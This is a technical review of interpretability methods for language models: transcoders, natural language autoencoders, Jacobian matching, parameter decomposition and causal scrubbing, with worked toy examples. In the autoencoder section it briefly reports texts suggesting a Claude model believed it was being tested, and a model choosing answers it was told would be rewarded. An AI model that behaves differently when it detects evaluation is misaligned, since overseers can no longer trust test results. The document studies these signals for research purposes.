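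Some successful interventions are weaker evidence. To change a feature, the researchers alter the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, hold them there, and let the original model compute the rest with attention fixed. Effects on features before that layer follow from the weights used to draw the graph, so they must agree with it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output. The researchers also often had to push features well beyond zero to change an answer, and they usually reported the layer where the effect was largest. They did choose the feature groups before measuring the effects. But the Dallas prompt is a selected success, since graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

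Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they disabled every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, and compared how the activations shifted. One layer later, the cosine similarity of the shifts (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) was about 0.8. After several layers the agreement was much worse, especially for the size of the shifts. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction errors but were slightly less faithful in this test.

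High agreement in outputs doesn't guarantee that a traced circuit will pass such tests either. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced how Qwen-3 models store facts from conversations and look them up later. The replacement for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, had a top-1 agreement of 98.7%. But disabling the ten features that appeared most often in its circuits for storing or looking up facts had no detectably larger effect than disabling random features. Disabling the ten main features for deciding whether to add, update or delete a fact had a clear effect. The small model may spread storage and lookup over many features, in which case a list of ten would miss most of the mechanism.

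### What matching behaviour can support

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that matching outputs are not enough to show that a replacement is faithful. They argue that matching behaviour supports only conclusions that behaviour can distinguish, and that the readable parts of a replacement may correspond to nothing in the original. This is again the gap between weak and strong equivalence, here for a replacement trained to be hard to tell apart from the original.

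Cross-layer transcoders have to match the output of every MLP as well as the final answer, which rules out many alternatives. But the objection also applies within a single layer. The transcoder that computes x + 3 matches the doubling MLP at the tested input, x = 3, even though it computes a different function.

Šekrst and Geld also give a partial reply. In the Dallas experiment, the features belong to the transcoder, but the answer "Sacramento" comes from the original model. If the transcoder misrepresented the original model's computation, it would tend to predict effects that don't occur. They conclude that intervening on the original model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because researchers still use the transcoder to decide what to change. That seems right, and it is a reason to also try interventions that don't depend on the transcoder's features.

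### Keeping a few of the original neurons

Simplifying the MLP without transcoder features can test whether those features are needed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons at each position, typically about 50, and set the rest to zero. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. This worked badly at first in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, with a high KL divergence from the original model's output and a reconstruction error above 1.

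Multiplying the pruned MLP's output by a trained matrix lowered the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but the reconstruction error remained substantially higher than theirs. The pattern was similar in other models. The matrix is the same for every input and receives only the pruned output, so it can't restore information that only the discarded neurons carried. Adding more trained terms lowered the reconstruction error further but did not improve the KL divergence.

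The transcoder had the lower reconstruction error, but the pruned neurons kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what the transcoder reproduces evidently matters little to the output. The comparison isn't quite even, because the correction was trained partly to lower KL divergence, which the standard transcoder loss doesn't include. Still, it shows that outputs can match closely without a low reconstruction error. Reconstruction error is convenient for training, but the choice of a replacement should also depend on KL divergence and the results of interventions.

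Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features nearly copy single neurons, with encoder and decoder weights that closely match the neuron's own. Across 13 public transcoders, these "neuron features" made up around half of the active features in late layers.

Neuron features appear to account for most of the transcoders' faithfulness to the MLP's internal steps. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly, for both the MLP and the transcoder. The cosine similarity between the two sets of measurements was about 0.3. It stayed about the same when they used only the neuron features, and was about 0.05 when they used only the other features.

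Neuron features are also more reproducible. When two transcoders with 32,000 features differed only in their random starting weights, about 9,800 features in one had a close match in the other, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. Increasing the width to a million features raised the number of matches only to 22,000. The original model doesn't change when researchers retrain the transcoder, so a feature that disappears after retraining is a doubtful description of that model.

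Transcoders are still better than neurons at detecting rare, specific things. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each phrase, then looked at the text that activated each most. The phrase appeared in that text for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. Some transcoders also gave attribution graphs with higher replacement scores. The study mainly covers separate transcoders for each layer, with only preliminary results for cross-layer ones, and its test of small changes doesn't show what happens under large interventions. It makes pruned neurons a serious alternative to transcoders, but doesn't show that transcoder features are useless.

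### Explanations that rebuild an activation

Natural language autoencoders make reconstruction the criterion for an explanation in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model. The first, the verbalizer V, receives an activation h and writes a short text t about it. The second, the reconstructor R, has only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Together they minimise

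$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(t)\|^2, \qquad t \sim V(h).$$

The formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first train both copies on Claude's summaries of the passage leading up to each activation. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

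The texts helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led them to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In their tests, the texts became more informative and the reconstructions improved during training, but the rate of false claims about the passage stayed roughly the same.

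*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tests this weakness. The experimenters trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal descriptions and the other from descriptions Claude had deliberately made false. Claude then judged the claims in the resulting texts.

| | Normal descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before joint training | 61% | 33% |
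| Variance explained after joint training | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible claims before joint training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilt the activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of the claims in its descriptions were implausible. This is probably because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and the activation came from that position. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of the normal descriptions, which covers the last word, still explained 67% of the variance. Both experiments were small and used an older model, and the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 were much more accurate. But Opus's autoencoder explained only 61% of the variance, so better reconstruction didn't accompany more accurate descriptions in that comparison either.

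Šekrst and Geld distinguish what identifies an activation from what describes its role. Suppose a text says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model's decision to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the second could be false or missing without affecting the score. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims, removing true ones increased the error more than removing false ones. However, removing false claims related to the passage also increased it more than removing unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the right activation, not truth. The deleted claims were all about the passage, so the test provides little evidence about claims that describe what the model is doing.

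Interventions can test such claims. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, the text describing its activation at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to end the second with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the text to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. In another test, the model was asked for an odd number but told that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the text describing its activation made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

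These results show that the activation affects the answer, but not that every description of the activation is right. The same problem arises when the texts suggest that a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such texts more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that only reflects how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way.

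## Two small networks whose replacements take different steps

Nobody has a full list of the steps that a large language model takes, so it is hard to check whether a transcoder has got them wrong. Researchers can read the steps directly in a network small enough to write out on paper, and they have built two such networks and trained transcoders to imitate them. In each case, a transcoder gave the right outputs on its training inputs but took different steps from the original network. One memorised an input that the original treats like any other, and the other skipped a whole layer.

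### A feature for one repeated input

The first network replaces every number in a list with its absolute value. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gave it two units for each number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

If the third number is −0.4, its first unit is 0 and its second is 0.4, so the output is 0.4. Each unit depends on only one number.

Olah trained transcoders on lists in which each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. They learned almost exactly the original's units. Olah then made some of the training inputs identical, using the point p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a new feature, which adds this to the output:

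$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

The product p · x is the sum of the first three numbers. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1 when the input is p, so it correctly outputs p. If only one or two of the first three numbers are non-zero, their sum is at most 2 and the feature is inactive. Olah calls this feature a datapoint feature. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three numbers had also changed so that they no longer responded to p.

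The absolute-value network has no unit for p, so only the transcoder memorised p. A language model, however, may well memorise a passage that appears thousands of times in its training data, and a faithful transcoder should then have a feature for that passage.

The transcoder learns a datapoint feature only if p recurs in its training data and the training penalises active features. The datapoint feature lets it handle p with one active feature instead of the three it would need with the original's units. This reduces the penalty only when p appears, so the total reduction depends on how often p appears multiplied by the strength of the penalty. When Olah varied both, their product determined whether datapoint features formed.

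To detect such features, Olah looked at what each one adds to the output at p. If feature i has the activation f_i(p) and the decoder W_i, its score is

$$m_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(W_i f_i(p)\cdot\hat p \;-\; \max_{j\le 3}\, W_i f_i(p)\cdot e_j\Big),$$

where p̂ is p scaled to length 1, and e_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. A feature that outputs the whole of p scores √3 − 1, or 0.73. A feature that outputs only the first number gives 0.58 − 1, which is negative, so it scores zero. The sum over all features measures how much the transcoder has memorised, though Olah calls the measure crude.

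Olah says researchers, Olah included, underestimated how much changed when they moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, and a description in unusual terms may be inconvenient without being misleading. Because a transcoder describes how the layer computes its output, it can be accurate on familiar data and still be wrong about that computation. Requiring a match with every layer's output doesn't prevent this error, because the datapoint feature fits within a single layer.

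This doesn't make autoencoders better than transcoders for studying computation. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two on a network whose true features are known. The output directions of the transcoder's features had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder, and the transcoder's reconstruction error was about a quarter as large.

### Comparing how outputs respond to small changes

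At p, the original and the transcoder give the same output. If we lower the first number from 1 to 0.9, the original returns (0.9, 1, 1) for the first three numbers. The datapoint feature now receives a sum of 2.9, so its activation falls to 0.9 and the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), lowering two outputs that should have stayed at 1.

A Jacobian is a table of such responses. The entry in row i and column j is the change in output i for each unit of change in input j, when the change is very small. For the first three numbers at p, the two tables are

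$$J_{\text{original}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss. Here that difference is 6, because each of the six entries off the diagonal contributes 1. For a layer with 2,560 inputs and 2,560 outputs, each table has over 6.5 million entries for every word, so computing them all would take an enormous amount of computing power.

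Random vectors make the comparison cheap. Let D be the difference between the tables, and let v be a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Dv\|^2=\sum_i\sum_{j,k}D_{ij}D_{ik}\,\mathbb{E}[v_jv_k]=\sum_{i,j}D_{ij}^2,$$

because the average of v_j v_k is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise. It is therefore enough to nudge the input in a random direction, compare how the two outputs shift, and repeat this with new directions during training. In the example, let each entry of v be 1 or −1. In two of the eight possible vectors, all three signs agree and ‖Dv‖² is 12. In the other six it is 4. The average is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4)/8, or 6, as it should be.

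With this extra term, the datapoint feature disappeared in Olah's experiment, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted. Changing λ or b could not have prevented the disappearance. A single feature responds to one combination of inputs and writes in one direction, so its Jacobian has rank one, while the original's has rank three at p. The squared difference between the original's Jacobian and any rank-one Jacobian is at least 2.

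Comparing weights directly would be less useful, because different weights can describe the same layer, for instance when its units are reordered. The Jacobian is the same for all of these weights, and it also depends on which units are active together, which the weights alone don't show.

Olah presents these results as preliminary and gives two reasons for caution. The first is that a transcoder might match the Jacobian without using the right features. For instance, the term 0.01 × ReLU(100x − 99.9) adds only 0.001 to the output at x = 1, so a penalty on the size of activations hardly affects it, but its slope there is 1. A transcoder could use many such terms to correct its slopes. Olah suggests also penalizing how much each feature contributes to the Jacobian.

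The other reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons, the layer's Jacobian should have one large component for that feature and nine small ones for other things those neurons help represent. A transcoder that copied all ten components would also copy this interference, so a perfect match isn't the right target.

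The match is far from perfect in real models, where Shabalin and Piotrowski found low similarity scores. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues studied an 18-layer model and found that the similarity seemed to get worse as transcoders grew. They point out that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed its number of active features.

Their alternative replaces each feature with a small matrix that acts on the layer's input when the feature is active, so a few active units can produce a Jacobian of much higher rank. With the same number of active units, its Jacobians were substantially closer to the original's. However, these units have no fixed output direction, which makes their role in a circuit harder to interpret.

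### A two-step calculation that becomes one step

The second network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each of which is 1 or −1. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set its weights by hand so that the calculation takes two layers. The first layer has four neurons, e to h, and the second has one, i. The table traces two of the 16 possible inputs.

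| Neuron | Rule | a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1 | Same, but d = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | ReLU(a − b − 1) | 1 | 1 |
| f | ReLU(b − a − 1) | 0 | 0 |
| g | ReLU(c − d − 1) | 0 | 0 |
| h | ReLU(d − c − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| i | ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1) | 1 | 0 |

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ. Neuron i is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d, which happens for four of the 16 inputs.

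Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. Its features can write to later layers as well as their own. When training penalised active features strongly enough, the transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight each detected one of the inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected one way in which a pair could fail to differ, and corrected the values for that pair.

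In effect, the transcoder had learned a lookup table. We can build a simple version of it for the final answer alone. The feature

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$$

is 1 for the input in the table's third column and 0 for the other 15. Three more features with different signs cover the other inputs for which the answer is yes. Together the four features give the right answer without using e, f, g or h.

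Setting h to 0 after the first layer shows the difference. For the input in the third column, this changes the original's answer from 1 to 0, but the lookup table's answer is still 1 because it depends only on a, b, c and d. Lange and colleagues also note that cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the original network, although the transcoder's circuit contains no such connection.

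Separate transcoders for each layer did not have this problem. The second layer's transcoder learned to read only e, f, g and h, and was active only when the answer was yes. The shortcut is possible only because a cross-layer feature can write to a layer whose input it never reads.

Ameisen and colleagues had hoped to limit such problems by training on varied data and by making the transcoder match every layer, not only the final output. In the Boolean network, the training data included every possible input and the transcoder matched both layers exactly, but neither precaution helped.

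### Why the shortcut costs less

The penalty on a cross-layer feature depends on its activation multiplied by the length of its decoder, and researchers usually calculate this length after joining the feature's decoders for all layers into one long vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of n layers, the joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2+\dots+1^2}=\sqrt n.$$

With an activation of 1, one feature that writes to 16 layers therefore counts as 4 before the tanh function, while 16 features that each write to one layer count as 16 in total. The tanh makes the difference larger by limiting the penalty on any single feature. Some transcoders instead keep a fixed number of features active, so the extra decoders add no penalty.

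For the traced input, e, h and i are all 1. A transcoder that copied the original would need three active features, with a total decoder length of 3. One feature that writes all three values has a decoder of length √3, or about 1.73. The datapoint feature in Olah's network achieves the same reduction by writing to three numbers at once. In both networks, the penalty favours one feature that responds to a whole situation over several features that each respond to part of it.

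Lange and colleagues argue that the shortcut can be worthwhile despite the number of features it requires, because some first-layer features have to be active anyway to reproduce the first layer's output, and giving them more decoders adds little overhead. But they accept that lookup tables may not be feasible when there are many more possible inputs. With k pairs instead of two, the original design needs 2k + 1 neurons, while the simple lookup table needs 2^k features. For two pairs, the lookup table is smaller, with four features against five neurons. For ten pairs, it needs 1,024 features against 21 neurons, and for 30 pairs, more than a billion features against 61 neurons. A language model can't memorise every sentence this way, though a transcoder could still take shortcuts for common phrases.

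### GPT-2 and the MIT licence

If the same thing happens in language models, a cross-layer transcoder should do too much of its computation in the early layers. To test this, Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active at a time. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. The separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer, so the activations alone don't explain the imbalance.

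They also traced circuits in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with transcoders that other researchers had released. With separate transcoders, features from all layers contributed about equally to the predicted word, but with the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers.

These results fit the theory but don't prove it, because even correct merging moves work to earlier layers. Cross-layer transcoders are meant to merge features that several layers only repeat or strengthen, such as the "Copenhagen" features Ameisen and colleagues described. To check whether a merge is correct, Lange and colleagues recommend interrupting what one layer passes to the next in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the later layer only strengthens a feature, and break if that layer turns an intermediate result into something new. They ran this test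 in the Boolean network but not in the language models.

Shabalin and Piotrowski add preliminary evidence from public cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They suggest the cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the original model. But a feature that several layers of the original model compute together wouldn't closely resemble a single neuron either.

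The most detailed example is how Gemma-2-2B recalls the MIT licence, a standard text that lets people reuse software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with a probability of nearly 100%. The two kinds of transcoder lead to different explanations:

- With separate transcoders, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The model seems to use general grammar, with some memorised information about the licence added to it.
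- With the cross-layer transcoder, the "sell" features connect mostly to features in the first two layers that identify particular words or are active all the time. The model seems to have simply memorised the text.

Lange and colleagues could not find a counterpart in the cross-layer circuit to the verb features. They checked that these features weren't specific to the licence. The features were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering against the features changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same intervention on an invented licence also changed the verbs to forms such as "publishing".

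This is fairly good evidence that Gemma represents something like the tense of verbs in a list, and that changing this representation affects the recalled text. It doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the representation when recalling the licence. Lange and colleagues say that either account could be right. The model may use a shallow lookup, in which case the separate transcoders contain intermediate steps that the model doesn't take. But Lange also mentions an unexplained finding that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorised sequences such as the licence, which is another reason to doubt the cross-layer account.

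Researchers can expect the model to behave similarly on a licence it has never seen if it applies general grammar, but not if it has only memorised the text.

### Whether wrong steps matter when the answers are right

The paper led to a dispute about what counts as unfaithful. One reader asked for inputs on which the Boolean network and its replacement give different outputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. For this reader, unfaithful steps matter only if they lead to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Lange replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, much as strong equivalence between programs does. For example, two models could both multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

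The simple lookup table shows how much depends on the choice of test. When e and h are both above zero, the original's answer is

$$\text{ReLU}(e+h-1)=\text{ReLU}\big((a-b-1)+(d-c-1)-1\big)=\text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3),$$

which is exactly what the lookup feature computes. The other sign patterns work in the same way, and if either pair differs by 1 or less, both versions return 0. The two therefore agree for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. Their Jacobians agree there too, so even Jacobian matching on the final answer would find nothing wrong.

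Outside this range they can differ. For a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the original's e is 2, so its answer is 1, while the lookup table returns 0. The reader's test would therefore expose this replacement only on inputs larger than the network was designed for, but setting h to 0 exposes it on an ordinary input. The transcoder that Lange and colleagues trained has different weights and might fail sooner.

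Another reader argued that a transcoder can represent the whole task faithfully in one layer, since one layer is enough to compute the answer. Lange disagreed, because the original takes two steps and a transcoder is meant to show how the original solved the task.

The first reader's standard, like Flanagan's view of ordinary programs, suits someone who only wants to predict outputs. Researchers who want to check whether a model works through a problem before answering also need to predict what happens when h changes, and they can't do that with a circuit that leaves out h.

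### Changing the penalty or decomposing the weights

Lange and colleagues think the most promising quick fix is to measure the length of a feature's decoder vector at each layer separately and add the lengths. A feature that writes equally to n layers would then count as n instead of √n, so it would no longer get a reduced penalty. They hadn't tested this. One researcher who tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers, perhaps partly because the tanh function still limits a feature's penalty however many layers it writes to.

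Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would prevent the longest jumps, but it wouldn't have helped in the Boolean network, where the shortcut skips only one step. In an 80-layer model, a five-layer limit would also reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. Lange and colleagues also suggest penalising large differences in activity between layers, though that could create false features in a layer that does very little.

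A more radical approach, called parameter decomposition, splits the network's own weights into parts instead of imitating its layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced it. The method treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and tries to split it into simpler vectors that add up to it, each responsible for one mechanism. The first version used gradients to estimate which parts mattered, but gradients are often a poor guide to causal effects. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these estimates with random ablations of the parts.

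In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a further version to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They wrote each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W\approx\sum_c U_c V_c^{\top},$$

where each piece reads one direction, V_c, and writes to another, U_c. A correction term makes up any remaining difference from W. The training has four aims:

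- the pieces should add up to the original weights;
- as few pieces as possible should be necessary for any given input;
- removing any combination of the unnecessary pieces, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged;
- each piece should be as simple as possible.

Each piece belongs to one weight matrix of the original, so no piece can read the inputs in the first layer and write the answer directly in the second. This rules out the kind of shortcut that the cross-layer transcoder took.

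The requirement to allow any combination of removals rules out another kind of lookup table. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for each training example that gives the right output for that example, then add one last piece so that the total equals the original weights. Each example would need only one piece, so the first two aims would be met, but the pieces would reveal nothing about how the network works. This decomposition fails the requirement because putting back some of the other examples' pieces would interfere with the answer. The requirement also means that pieces that cancel each other out count as necessary. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output.

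Bushnaq and colleagues could not test every combination, so they tested random ones and ones that an optimiser chose to do as much damage as possible. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and about 205 of them were necessary for each word or word fragment. When they kept only the necessary pieces, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the pieces miss a good deal of what it learned later.

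With standard training methods, the decomposition balanced accuracy against the number of active parts better than either kind of transcoder. That advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objective, although the decomposition still performed better when the test differed from the training.

The decomposition is also much less robust than its aims require. When the optimiser had 20 steps to find a harmful combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces, the KL divergence from the original's output was 0.83. With 80 steps it was 3.8, and with 320 it was 40.2. Removing the wrong combination of pieces that the method labels unnecessary can therefore change the output drastically.

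Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness to the ablations people are likely to perform in practice, but they don't yet know how much robustness is enough. They don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because an optimiser can combine tiny amounts of interference from many unused parts into a large effect. Olah gives a similar reason for not matching a Jacobian perfectly.

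## Testing an explanation by swapping activations in a bracket classifier

Removing the parts of a network that an explanation leaves out tests only some of what the explanation implies. Most explanations also imply that the remaining parts treat certain inputs alike. Researchers can check this by taking a part's activation from one such input and using it in a run on another. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turned this check into a general procedure and tried it on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The paper's most detailed explanation scored 72%, but a constant guess would have scored 87%.

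### Swapping everything that the explanation allows

Causal scrubbing requires a diagram of the network's computation, a simpler diagram that serves as the explanation, and a pairing between the steps of the explanation and parts of the network. For each paired part, the procedure picks a random input that gives the corresponding step the same value as the current input does, and uses the activation from that input. It then does the same for everything that feeds into that activation. Parts that the explanation leaves out get their activations from random inputs. If the explanation is right, the network should do its task as well as before.

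In a version of Redwood Research's example, a network receives three whole numbers from 0 to 9 and answers yes or no. According to the explanation, unit A computes whether the first number is above 3, unit B computes whether the second number is above 3, the answer is yes if either is true, and a third unit, C, has no effect. For the input (8, 0, 7), the correct answer is yes.

1. For A, pick another input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 9, 1). Compute A from this 4, with the second and third numbers taken from a random input.
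2. For B, pick an input whose second number is not above 3, such as (2, 1, 6). Compute B from this 1, again with the other numbers taken from a random input.
3. Take C's activation from any input.
4. Let the last layer combine the three activations, and check whether the answer is still yes.

Suppose A actually responds only to numbers above 5. Then it is inactive for the 4, and the network answers no. The procedure can choose any first number from 4 to 9, and 4 and 5 both cause the mistake, so a third of the swaps for this input expose the wrong threshold. But if the test inputs almost never started with 4 or 5, the explanation would pass.

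The explanation only has to specify which inputs A treats alike, not what A's activation looks like when the first number is above 3. Redwood Research considers this enough for a meaningful test, though not enough to rule out every wrong explanation.

Redwood Research swaps activations instead of setting them to zero or to their average because later layers may depend on how the activations normally vary. Suppose a network has a backup component that takes over whenever the main one outputs zero. Setting the main component to zero activates the backup, so the network still works and the main component looks useless. If the main component's activation is instead replaced with one from another input, the backup stays off and the network makes mistakes, which shows that the main component matters.

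### Two checks for balanced brackets

The bracket classifier has three layers with two attention heads each. It reads up to 40 round brackets and correctly classifies about 99.99% of the random test strings.

Redwood's researchers thought the classifier works roughly as follows. Reading from right to left, it adds one to the depth for each closing bracket and subtracts one for each opening bracket. A string balances if the depth ends at zero and never falls below zero on the way. The string `())` fails the first check because its depth ends at 1. The string `())(` has equal numbers of both brackets but fails the second check because the depth falls to −1 at the rightmost bracket.

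Four heads seemed to account for most of the classifier's behavior. A "tally head" in the first layer computes the share of opening brackets between each position and the end of the string. In later layers, two "count heads" pass on whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and a "depth head" passes on whether the depth ever falls below zero.

To test the simplest explanation, the researchers replaced each count head's output with its output on a random string that had the same result on the count check. They replaced the depth head's output with its output on a string that had the same result on the depth check, and took all other direct contributions to the answer from a random string. They then made the explanation more accurate or more detailed.

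| Explanation | Loss | Share of loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| A: count heads compare the numbers of brackets, depth head checks the depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| B: as A, but the count heads also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| C: as B, and the count heads rely on the tally head and the first bracket | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
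| D: as B, and the depth head combines a separate check at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| E: as D, with a more accurate version of the tally | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| C and E together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| None (answers shuffled between strings) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

Explanation B corrected a mistake in A. No string that starts with a closing bracket can balance, and the count heads respond to such strings as unbalanced even when they have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under explanation A, the procedure sometimes replaced a count head's output on a balanced string with its output on one of these strings. Excluding them reduced the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. Explanation A had scored 88%, so nobody could have told from the score alone that it was wrong.

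Scores usually fall as an explanation becomes more detailed, because more detail allows more swaps, and even a small error in the explanation can then lower the score a lot. In explanation D, the depth head's input at each position comes from a different string, so one run can mix 40 strings. If 2% of these inputs wrongly carry a sign of imbalance, 55% of runs (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) will include at least one, which may be enough for the depth head to reject the string. The loss on balanced strings was indeed very high, at 3.61.

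### What the share of recovered loss means

The share of loss recovered compares the network's loss after swapping with two reference values:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{swapped}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

L_shuffled is the loss when the network's answers are paired with the wrong strings. It is high because the network gives each of its answers a probability near 1, and wrong answers with such high probabilities greatly increase the loss. About 26% of the test strings balance, so a program that always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a much lower loss of −0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74, or 0.57. Its share of loss recovered is (4.30 − 0.57)/4.30, or 87%.

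The combined explanation therefore has a higher loss than a guess that ignores the input. Redwood's researchers acknowledged this but still thought the explanation meaningful, because the network remains very confident after the swaps and its loss would probably fall a lot if they adjusted its confidence. The network's 82% accuracy after the swaps partly supports them, since always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%.

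The scores are more useful for comparing explanations. When the researchers replaced the tally head's output in explanation C with its output on a random string, the score fell only from 88% to 84%. The tally head evidently matters, but 84% alone would have looked like a success. Their first, simple account of how a two-layer language model repeats earlier text recovered 35% of the loss. Allowing information to flow along more routes raised this to 86%, which showed them what the simple account had missed. A researcher on the project later said their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret causal scrubbing's numbers.

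An average loss can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 for one string and 0.1 for another, and the swaps reverse this:

| String | Original: probability of the right answer | Original: loss | After swaps: probability of the right answer | After swaps: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Second | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
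| Average | | 1.20 | | 1.20 |

The share of loss recovered is 100%, but the two versions differ on every string. Redwood's researchers deliberately accepted this. If an explanation had to reproduce the result for each input, it would also have to explain noise, and even a network with random weights would need an elaborate explanation. This choice is reasonable for explaining why a network performs well on average, but not for finding out which inputs it gets wrong.

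Some false explanations pass for other reasons. An explanation that treats the whole network as one step always scores 100%, because the only swaps it allows leave the answer unchanged. A more detailed explanation can also score too well. When the researchers split the depth head's input at each position into several parts and took each part from a different string, the explanation made stronger claims, yet its score rose from 77% to 84% because mixing the parts diluted the misleading signs of imbalance. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make the explanation more specific in whatever way lowers the score most. The adversary could, for instance, require all the parts to come from the same string, which would bring the score back to 77%.

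### Changing a step and predicting the new answer

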